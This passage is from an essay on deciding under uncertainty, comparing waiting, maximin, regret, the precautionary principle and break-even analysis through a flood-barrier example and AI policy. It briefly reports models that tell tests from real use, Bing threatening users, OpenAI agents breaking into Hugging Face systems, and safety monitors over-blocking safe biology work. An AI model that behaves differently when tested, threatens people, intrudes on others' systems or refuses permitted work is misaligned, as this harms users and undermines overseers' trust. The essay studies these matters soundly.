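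Never building beats building now only if *q* is below 10%, which means an overall flood chance below 2%, the same action threshold as before. Waiting beats building now if *q* is below about 29%, which means an overall flood chance below 5.8%. Because the study is free, waiting also beats never building at any *q* above zero. A council that waits is therefore assuming much less than one that decides never to build. It may not even need to settle on a single value of *q*. If its members would accept any value from 1% to 25%, they can't say whether building now is better than never building, but waiting is better than both across that range.

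The limit depends heavily on how much of the danger comes before the answer. In this table, the total risk is always 20 points if the hazard is real.

| Flood risk before the study reports (points) | Waiting beats building now if *q* is below | Equivalent overall chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 29% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% |

If only 1 point of risk falls before the study's results arrive, a councillor can think the hazard is more likely real than not and still be right to wait. In the last row, the results arrive after all the danger has passed, so waiting has the same effect as never building. A decision to wait depends mainly on whether the harm is expected before the results, and someone can have good evidence about that while knowing little about *q*.

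Waiting also costs money, even when it is the right choice. At a *q* of 20%, building now costs 30 million, waiting for the study costs 26.9 million, and waiting a year and then building without a study costs 34.9 million. The information is worth 8 million to a town that has already decided to wait, but the delay itself costs 4.9 million, so the town gains only 3.1 million by waiting. A council that quoted only the 8 million would exaggerate the case for delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these two measures, which economists often confuse. The 8 million corresponds to Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, and the 3.1 million to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in the theory of investment.

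### A study that fails or never starts

If nobody does the study, the council will know no more in a year than it does now. It can build then, at an expected cost of 10 + 124.5*q*, which is worse than building now at any *q* above zero. Or it can go without a barrier, at an expected cost of 200*q*, which is better than building now only if *q* is below 10%. The higher limit of 29% depended entirely on the study. Without one, a council that says it is waiting acts as if the chance of a flood were below 2%, like any other council that does nothing.

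A study that may not reach an answer falls in between. If it has an even chance of being inconclusive, and the council would then build, waiting beats building now only if *q* is below about 17%. If the study instead always reaches an answer but wrongly clears a real hazard one time in five, the limit is about 21%.

If the study costs 1 million, waiting for it is the best choice only if *q* is between about 1.5% and 26%. A council that spends the money is therefore acting as if the risk were too large to ignore but too small to build against yet, which inaction alone would not show. The objection that the council has treated the risk as negligible is wrong about its behaviour as well as its beliefs.

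### The delay fallacy

Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* (2004) lists, alongside the ostrich's fallacy, a delay fallacy, which is the argument that we should not decide now because we will know more if we wait. His main objection is that the problem may get worse in the meantime. In the town's case, that worsening is the 5 points of risk. He adds that research can't settle every question, at least not soon, and that new findings often raise new doubts. Because people can always expect to know more later, they can use the same argument at every stage. A council that accepts it this year will have to accept it next year too, and will move down the table one row at a time without ever deciding not to build.

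Hansson is right that the argument is invalid as it stands, but it can be repaired by adding the premises that the new information could change the decision and that it will come before too much of the harm does. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2013), who reproduced much of the list on her blog, remarked that each fallacy has a converse. The converse here would be that we should act now because the problem may get worse if we wait. That argument is just as incomplete, because the town would waste 10 million if it built the barrier a month before a reliable study showed that there was no hazard.

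Hansson also distinguishes between announcing an effect that doesn't exist and missing one that does. Scientists generally consider the first error worse, so they demand strong proof. When a chemical might poison people, missing the effect is often worse. A person who waits for the level of proof a journal would require is therefore applying a standard scientists developed for a different purpose.

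### Why evidence about AI is slow to arrive

In AI policy, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the same problem an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*: governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report, which more than 100 experts contributed to, makes no policy recommendations, but it gives reasons to doubt that evidence will come quickly.

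Companies test their models before release, but a good result doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite research on language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use. Because such tests sometimes miss real hazards, they should carry less weight in a decision to wait.

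AI developers know what their models were trained on and what went wrong during development, but they keep much of this to themselves, and their best internal systems are often ahead of anything outsiders can examine. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't repeat the work. Companies that delay a product for more tests may also lose customers to less careful rivals. Gollier and Treich (2003) argued on theoretical grounds that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

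Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A government that waits may therefore be late, but one that acts may write rules that are soon out of date. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when they answer questions, which these rules don't count.

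### Rules that produce the evidence

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring the results and revising. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to waiting more directly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating may never get it.

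Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules would improve that understanding. They list 15 examples, including registers of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted most of the 15, and the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government institute to study the risks.

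They also explain why evidence may not appear if governments wait. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published what had caused it. A long run without accidents can also mislead people. Engineers had taken some comfort from the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

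Process regulation, such as incident reports and outside assessments, corresponds to the study in the town example. A politician who supports it but calls limits on AI premature is waiting for better evidence. One who opposes both, on the grounds that nobody has shown the danger, is like a council that says it is waiting for a study but refuses to commission one. I think this is the most important point in the dispute, and it holds however probable a catastrophe is.

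Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they turn to history. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a physicist who in 1990 called the science too uncertain to justify drastic action on the climate. Both sound much like recent opponents of AI regulation. But waiting turned out badly in these examples, and a fair test would also count warnings about harms that never happened. The comparison shows that industries have abused the argument for waiting, which is a good reason to check who is making it, but it can't show that the argument is wrong about AI.

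Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues describe the risk of unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible compared with the risks from AI, which assumes that the risks from AI are large enough to matter. They need only claim, more cautiously, that the rules are a small burden compared with the value of what they might reveal. Some worry that the rules would lead to stricter regulation, but Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information they revealed persuaded people.

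### The best case for waiting

A good argument for delay has to explain the downsides of early action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely, because many services would depend on the same few models and only those companies' researchers could study them closely. If they are right, the restriction would be like a barrier that might increase the risk of a flood, and a higher *q* would be no reason to build it.

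They also argue that early rules can lock in categories before anyone understands the technology. A law might label all uses of AI in insurance high-risk, although reading a scanned form is far less dangerous than deciding a claim. Or it might treat every decision without a human in the loop as unsupervised, which could discourage companies from developing better kinds of supervision. These are real drawbacks of acting early, and they persist until the rules change.

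In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions tend to grow. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so limits on the leading companies would gain a few months at most unless governments extended them to everyone else. They compare this with American attempts to restrict encryption software. That example partly counts against them, because courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions. A few months could also be valuable if people used them to prepare. But if restrictions gain months and the relevant research takes years, governments can't justify them as a way to gain time for learning.

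Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want to hold AI policy to a high standard of evidence. Yet *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a goal of policy, and recommends incident reports, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, all of which also appear in Casper's paper. The two sides disagree about whether governments should restrict AI now, but much less about whether governments should be gathering evidence.

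### How to tell waiting from ignoring

An outsider can check whether a council has made the arrangements that waiting requires, even without knowing whether it intends to reconsider the barrier. Someone has to be working on the question. The council has to set a deadline for its decision, because without one it can repeat the delay fallacy every year. It also has to say beforehand which findings would make it build, or its members could answer any result by asking for a better study.

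The condition for acting is the easiest part to leave vague. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy and proposed four milestones, including a classification of the risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when the milestones had been met, and that existing work arguably meets some of them already. A government that adopted such milestones could wait indefinitely without breaking its commitment.

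A useful condition also covers an inconclusive study. Suppose the town's year ends with no flood and the engineers still can't say whether the hazard is real. On the figures above, the council should now build the barrier if *q* is above about 13% and not if it is lower. With no further study to wait for, it has to make the judgment it put off a year earlier, on much the same evidence.

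## Decision rules that need no single probability

A council whose study is inconclusive still has to decide whether to build the barrier. If its members can't settle on a probability, they can use decision rules that economists and statisticians devised for this situation. Some use no probabilities, and others need only a range. A council that followed one of these rules would usually build, although people who say that a risk can't be estimated often assume that this is a reason to leave things alone.

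### Four rules applied to the barrier

The council first needs a list of situations that its choice doesn't affect. Either the river will rise high enough to flood an unprotected town, or it won't. The engineers agree that the barrier halves the chance of a flood, so if the river does rise that high, the barrier has an even chance of holding. In that case, the average cost with a barrier is 10 million plus half of 1,000 million, or 510 million.

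| Cost in millions | River rises | River stays low |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 1,000 | 0 |
| Barrier | 510 | 10 |

Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the council looks only at the worst result of each option and takes the option whose worst result is least bad. At worst, it loses 1,000 million if it doesn't build and 510 million if it does, so it builds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that people using maximin only have to rank the possible results, without saying how much worse one is than another.

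Minimax regret does require such amounts. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the cheapest choice in the same situation. A town without a barrier pays 490 million more than it needed to if the river rises, while a town with one wastes 10 million if the river stays low. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again the barrier, at 10 million compared with 490 million.

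The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951 that also takes account of the best result. The decision-maker chooses a weight *a* for the best result of each option, gives the remaining weight to the worst, and compares the averages:

- no barrier: 1,000(1 − *a*)
- barrier: 10*a* + 510(1 − *a*)

The barrier has the lower average unless *a* is above 98%. A council that follows this rule and refuses to build must therefore be giving the worst case less than 2% of the weight. This is the same action threshold as in the original example, because 1 − *a* replaces the probability *p* in the calculation. The weight affects the decision as a probability would, even if the council calls *a* its degree of optimism.

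Hurwicz's weight on the best case isn't always equivalent to a probability, because it applies to whichever outcome is best for the option being valued rather than to a fixed event. In Ellsberg's experiment, the expected winnings from a bet on the unknown urn could be anything from $0 to $100. A player who gives the best case a weight of 40% values that bet at $40 whether it is on red or on black. The player therefore prefers the known urn's expected $50 both times, and no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both choices.

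Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maximin expected utility, published in 1989, applies to people with interval credences. The decision-maker finds each option's worst expected result across her range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose worst result is best. The lawyer's range for a flood is 0.1% to 30%. Her worst expected cost is 300 million without the barrier and 160 million with it, so she votes to build. With the same range, she could vote either way under maximality, and under Bewley's rule she had to keep the status quo.

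### The probability each rule implies

How much the town would pay depends on the rule. This table shows each option's score when the barrier costs 10 million (lower is better) and the price above which the council would not build it.

| Rule | No barrier | Barrier | Builds below this price (millions) | Equivalent flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1,000 | 510 | 500 | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 490 | 10 | 250 | 50% |
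| Hurwicz, 50% on the best case | 500 | 260 | 250 | 50% |
| Hurwicz, 99% on the best case | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1% |
| Maximin expected utility, 0.1% to 30% | 300 | 160 | 150 | 30% |

The last column shows the probability at which someone minimising expected cost would stop building at the same price. A council that follows maximin acts as if the river were certain to rise, and one that follows minimax regret acts as if the chance were even. So even if the council declines to estimate a probability, the rule it follows implies one.

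*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes this kind of reasoning as deciding "as if the probabilities are unfavorable". It contrasts this with a second basis for caution, giving worse outcomes extra attention for their own sake. An observer who sees the council build a barrier can't tell which of the two reasons it had, or whether it simply thought a flood likely.

He can learn more from a refusal, provided he knows the rule. If the lawyer follows maximin expected utility and votes against the barrier, every probability in her range must be 2% or less. The claim about behaviour is then true of her in nearly its original form. But most people who leave a risk alone have never named a rule. Those who defend their inaction by saying that nobody knows the probability are relying on an unstated rule that favours leaving things as they are, such as Bewley's or an extremely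 optimistic version of Hurwicz's. Ignorance alone would not have led them to inaction, so a critic can ask why they chose that rule.

### What maximin and regret get wrong

Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, that choice would yield an average of 6.99 instead of 14.9. In the town, a council that followed maximin would pay 499 million for the barrier even if the river had a one-in-a-million chance of rising and the barrier would save an average of 500.

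Defenders of maximin can reply that they recommend it only when nobody knows the probability. But people often know that a probability is tiny without knowing how tiny, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge.

Maximin does not always lead to protection either. In an example Hansson published in 1997, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without. Someone using maximin would therefore leave the lake alone. Someone using minimax regret would treat it, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

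The town's barrier has the same weakness. The figure of 510 million is an average over the cases where the barrier holds and where it fails. If the council treats a failed barrier as a separate possibility, its worst case is 1,010 million, which is 10 million worse than the worst case without a barrier, so under maximin it should not build. Hansson thinks maximin is right about the lake because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. In 1993, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it also counts the benefits people forgo.

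But an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list, including ones nobody will take. Suppose a developer offers to build on the meadows that absorb high water. This would earn the town 600 million if the river stayed low and cost it 2,000 million if the river rose. Adding the offer raises the regret of both original options when the river stays low, because the town could have earned the 600 million.

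| Maximum regret (millions) | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 490 | 600 |
| Barrier | 10 | 610 |
| Accept the offer | not listed | 1,490 |

The council should now do nothing, although it will reject the developer's offer and has learned nothing new about the river. It is hard to see how an offer the council rejects could make the barrier worse than no barrier, even if a chance of earning 600 million is arguably a real consideration. An official who wanted to stop the barrier would only need to propose a sufficiently reckless alternative.

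### The precautionary principle

Stewart (2025) counts maximin, maximin expected utility, minimax regret and, in some settings, Hurwicz's rule among the forms of precaution. Governments have mostly adopted precaution as a principle stated in words. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this principle, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments must not treat scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

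This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require anyone to act. Its effect also depends on what "cost-effective" means. If it means the cheapest way to achieve a given amount of protection, the council can identify such a measure without knowing how likely a flood is. If it means worth the money, the council needs to know whether the probability of a flood is above the action threshold, which it couldn't determine.

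About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Their version says that people should take precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. A government that followed it would restrict an activity by default until its proponents showed that it was safe.

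Neither version requires anyone to believe that harm is likely. Some writers have suggested that precaution should affect beliefs too. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that this would distort people's beliefs about the world by making them discount evidence in only one direction. A council can avoid this problem by keeping its opinion about the river separate from its policy, so that it builds a barrier while still thinking a flood improbable.

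### Gardiner's restricted maximin

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by limiting maximin to cases where it seems reasonable. He took most of his conditions from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, a person may use maximin if:

- she cannot know the probabilities, or has only extremely insecure knowledge of them;
- she cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
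- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes she is considering are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks the principle also fits climate change, where people disagree mainly about whether the conditions hold.

The town's barrier doesn't meet the conditions for maximin very well, even though floods are a realistic possibility and nobody knows their probability. Maximin has to guarantee a result the town can live with, but the barrier fails half the time, and the old quarter is then destroyed. A full set of defences that cost 30 million and stopped every flood would meet the conditions much better. Many real precautions, like the barrier, reduce a risk without removing it.

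The bioethicist David Resnik has argued that the condition about realism need not be a judgment of probability, although it looks like one. He thinks a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for example because it resembles past cases or follows from a theory that explains a lot. A plausible threat, in his view, may still be almost certain not to happen. This seems right, and it means that someone who declines to give a number can still be asked whether a threat is plausible. But the original objection to maximin then applies again, because a plausible threat may be so improbable that an expensive precaution makes no sense.

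*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. Steel objects instead, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), that the conditions make the decision too easy. For example, the full defences cost 30 million whatever the river does, so maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule with any weight below 97% on the best case all recommend them. This example can't show which rule to keep when protection is expensive or unreliable.

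### Precaution against precautions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that this "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because regulations carry risks too. He thinks, however, that no reasonable person could reject the Rio wording.

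One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. People with less money tend to be less healthy, and some economists estimate that every $7 million of regulatory spending causes one death. On that estimate, which others dispute, the new limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. It might also drive people from public supplies to more contaminated private wells. Someone who has to avoid every possible cause of death can neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

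Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one danger at a time, often a new or vivid one. The same narrow focus can make inaction look safe. A council that says "better safe than sorry" to avoid spending public money on a flood barrier is considering the cost of the barrier but not the risk of flooding.

Sunstein accepts worst-case reasoning in some cases. *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but names four conditions under which it is attractive, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His book *Laws of Fear* accepts maximin for potentially catastrophic risks to which existing science can't assign probabilities, and applies this to global warming. *‘We simply do not know’*, which borrows Keynes's phrase for its title, raises the same question about AI. One difficulty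 there is that maximin gives no weight to the enormous benefits some people expect from the technology.

### Steel's reply

Steel sees Sunstein's argument as half of a dilemma, in which the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial and the strong version is incoherent. He argues that a minimum standard of evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the standard too. He also rejects the suggestion that doctors who give antibiotics before surgery as a precaution need to consider only the danger of infection, since resistant bacteria are an obvious reason to be careful with antibiotics.

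Steel replies to the charge of triviality that the weak version rules out some ways of making decisions. A council might have a policy of building flood barriers only when engineers have shown that the expected savings exceed the price. If nobody can estimate the chance of a flood, the council will never build a barrier under that policy, however cheap the barrier is or however bad the flood would be. Steel thinks people should avoid decision rules that can prevent action in this way when the science is uncertain.

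He answers the charge of incoherence by appealing to proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that people prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. The amount of evidence and harm needed to trigger the principle can vary from case to case.

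With the arsenic figures, a version that forbids any policy with a credible risk of 20 deaths a year rules out both limits, so it can't justify either. A version with a threshold of 50 deaths rules out only the old limit, so it can justify the new one. No threshold would rule out only the new limit. Steel's test gives the same answer here as comparing the worst cases, although he could also reach that answer by demanding better evidence that regulatory spending causes deaths.

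This answers Sunstein where one danger is clearly greater or better supported than the other, but not where both are credible and similar in scale. Some people fear that unrestricted AI will lead to catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would make catastrophe more likely. If both fears deserve to be taken seriously, a version of the principle that forbids either course may also forbid the other, and the principle can't guide the choice until somebody compares the two risks.

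### When AI developers can't rule out a capability

Some AI companies have adopted a precautionary rule for their own models. They test whether a new model could, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such tests are often inconclusive, so how a company responds to an unclear result matters a great deal.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a threshold that the company had set by May of that year. It covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for any model that reached the threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. The protections therefore applied unless someone established a reason to do without them.

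Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had been far enough below the threshold for stricter protections that Anthropic could rule out the need for them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with them. They included separate AI models that screen requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

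OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as "High" in biology and chemistry but says the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already come close to that level, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI later applied the same precautionary classification to gpt-5-thinking.

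In one test, OpenAI had people with no background in biology answer questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, with and without the agent. Their average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. These seemingly reassuring results couldn't show that the underlying model lacked the capability, because the test was designed to detect only a large effect and the participants used a version of the product rather than a model without safeguards.

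The third case dates from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests showed that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

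No set of tests could strictly prove that a model lacks an ability, so "cannot rule out" can't be meant literally in any of these cases. Anthropic also had to decide that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level of protection. The companies are judging that a capability has become credible enough to act on, much as Gardiner's rule requires the outcomes to be realistic. This judgment is less than a probability estimate, but the companies couldn't apply their rule without it.

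### What a false alarm costs

If the capability proves absent, the safeguards will have burdened the company and its users without preventing any harm. In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, about a quarter of the conversations that a first filter labelled as biology were about something else. That error mostly wastes computing power, because the filter only passes conversations on to a second monitor. About 35% of what the second monitor flagged as dangerous was harmless, although OpenAI had chosen difficult examples for this test. The company set the monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses. Expert testers also reported 25 cases in which the system seemed too cautious about safe biology.

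OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" for Astra. The company estimated that monitoring models raised the computing power needed to run them by roughly 20%. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. The classification was not the only cause, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI warned that the released model's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems. Sunstein's objection applies here, since a delay in fixing a security flaw is also a risk.

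Some of the effort would be useful even after a false alarm, because Anthropic wanted to develop and refine its protections before it needed them, and expected later models to need them. It also limited the burden of the protections, consistent with Steel's idea of proportionality. The screening covered a narrow range of weapons-related content, vetted users could get exemptions, and the company could remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

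It is reasonable to take a cheap precaution on a weak suspicion. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would cause an average of 10 billion in damage without safeguards, and that safeguards costing 50 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model has the capability is above 1%. Cancelling the model would prevent all the damage, but if that cost 4 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%. An outsider therefore shouldn't infer from the safeguards that the company thinks its model is probably dangerous, just as they shouldn't infer from an unbuilt barrier that the council thinks a flood improbable.

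Changing the default also changes a company's incentive to test. If a company has to add protections only after someone shows that a model is dangerous, it can save money by testing less. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that tests less has to keep the protections, so it has a reason to find out whether the model is dangerous. But this works only if the company applies the rule honestly, and the company judges its own tests. A critical post about OpenAI's release, *ChatGPT Agent*, complains that OpenAI's standard for High security controls is so vague that an outsider could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

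## Choosing policies that hold across a range of probabilities

Someone who can't estimate how likely a harm is may still be able to work out how likely it would have to be to change the decision. They can start by comparing the available policies, find the probability at which each stops being the best choice, and only then consider how likely the harm is. Two people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree about whether it is above or below that threshold.

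### Break-even analysis

The simplest method of this kind is break-even analysis, which American regulators use when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that the agency ask how high the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. This problem often came up at the White House office that reviews federal regulations, which he ran from 2009 to 2012.

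The official guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003. Under it, agencies calculate how small an unquantified benefit could be before a rule's net benefits fell to zero. They can also look for "switch points", the values of an uncertain figure at which a different option becomes the best one. The budget office issued a new version in November 2023. In early 2025 President Trump ordered that version revoked and the old one restored, and the office did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, finds the 2003 guidance still useful, though he thinks a wider scope would have improved it.

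In 2012 the US Department of Justice issued rules to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of about $470 million a year. The department couldn't say how many rapes the rules would prevent. It used a survey and the compensation that victims receive to put a value on preventing each one. It then calculated that the benefits would equal the cost if the rules prevented 1,671 of about 260,000 rapes a year, or 0.6%. Sunstein thinks this was broadly the right approach, but says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many.

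The same calculation works when the unknown figure is a probability. Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $5 billion and makes a $1 trillion financial crisis less likely. To break even, the rule has to lower the chance of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points. If the chance is 10%, the rule has to remove a twentieth of the risk. If it is 1%, the rule has to remove half. If it is below 0.5%, the rule costs more than it would save even if it removed the risk entirely.

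In another of his examples, airport scanners cost $900 million and a terrorist attack could cost far more, so the agency concludes that even a very small chance of preventing one is enough to justify them. The chance required depends on how much damage an attack would do. If an attack would cost $9 billion, the scanners would have to lower the chance of one by 10 percentage points to justify their cost, and few people would call that very small.

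Once officials have a break-even figure, they need a way to judge whether the real figure is above it. Sunstein thinks this is easiest when they know a minimum or maximum for the missing benefit. Otherwise they can compare it with something that already has a price. Suppose a rule would cost $200 million and make the water in 20 small lakes slightly cleaner. To break even, the cleaner water would have to be worth $10 million a lake, more than the roughly $9 million at which American agencies then valued preventing one death. If the same $200 million covered 200,000 lakes, the cleaner water would have to be worth only $1,000 a lake.

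Simple errors can distort such comparisons. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the costs exceeded the benefits it could value in dollars by about $200 million. Sunstein suggests that easier parking might close most of the gap, since valuing it at $30 a car would add $180 million in benefits. That total requires six million cars, but the draft of his article gives the number as 60,000, which would add only $1.8 million.

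Officials can also make a break-even figure look better by dividing it into small pieces. When the Department of Justice required more accessible toilets, it calculated that one part of the rule would be worthwhile if each use were worth about $2.20 to a disabled person in dignity, safety and independence. Sunstein objects that someone who used the toilet twice a day at work would make about 600 visits a year, so even at $2 a visit the cost would be $1,200 a year. The town could do the same with its flood barrier, since 10 million divided among 10,000 residents over forty years is about 7 cents each per day.

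Break-even analysis doesn't always settle the decision. The lawyer on the council thinks the chance of a flood could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%. The barrier's threshold of 2% falls inside that range, so she can't use it to decide how to vote, as she could if it were 0.05% or 40%. In such cases, officials can only state the conditions under which a rule would be worth its cost. Critics may say that an agency that goes ahead on that basis is following a hunch and might as well flip a coin. Sunstein admits that this objection has considerable force, but replies that the agency has at least published its assumptions, so others can dispute them and later test them.

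Testing them may be harder than he suggests. Surveys could hardly distinguish a 0.6% fall in prison rape from ordinary year-to-year changes, and nobody could observe a half-point fall in the chance of a financial crisis. Publishing the assumptions still helps people who want to dispute the decision now. As Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) points out, the president and his appointees make the final decision in any case, so the question is how analysts can help them.

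Agencies could also use break-even analysis to avoid the harder work of measuring benefits. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method unless it diverts attention and money from that work. That could happen at the EPA, which stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air in January 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), is considering alternative techniques. Readers would learn more from a break-even figure than from no figure, but less than from the ranges the agency used to publish.

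### A third option for the river

Suppose the council has a third option, a warning system that costs 1 million. Gauges upstream would give volunteers time to put up temporary boards along the bank, which would cut the chance of a flood by a fifth. The boards would stand in the same place as the barrier, so the town would gain nothing by having both. As before, a flood costs 1,000 million and *p* is its probability without protection.

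| Option | Expected cost (millions) | Best if the chance of a flood is |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000*p* | below 0.5% |
| Warning system | 1 + 800*p* | between 0.5% and 3% |
| Barrier | 10 + 500*p* | above 3% |

The third option changes what an observer can infer. When the barrier was the only protection available, a council that did nothing acted as if the chance of a flood were below 2%. Now it acts as if the chance were below 0.5%, because at any higher figure it should at least have bought the warning system. The claim that ignoring a risk amounts to judging it improbable is therefore stronger for councils that turn down every precaution. It is weaker for those that turn down only the expensive one, since a council that buys the warning system may put the chance at anything up to 3%.

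### Starting from the policies

Break-even analysis becomes awkward when several things are uncertain at once. Lempert and colleagues contrast two ways of handling such problems. In the first, "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and analysts use them to rank the policies. Lempert and colleagues accept that this often works very well for problems with clear boundaries. For climate change, they fear that the experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and that officials will believe whichever figures suit their values. In the second approach, "assess-risk-of-policy", analysts start with the policies and look for the uncertainties that would change the choice between them.

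Robust decision making, which Lempert helped to develop at RAND, is a way of doing the second on a computer. A robust policy is one that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions. To find one, analysts:

1. list the policies that people are considering;
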